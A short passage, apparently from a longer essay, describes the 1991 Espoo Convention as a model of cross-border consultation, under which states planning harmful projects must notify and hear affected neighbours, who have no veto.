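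Environmental law offers a more modest model. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause significant harm across a border, such as a nuclear power station, must notify the countries at risk, let their public comment, and take the comments into account before it decides. The neighbours can object in time but have no veto, so the convention requires consultation, not consent. Neither the United States nor China is a party to it.
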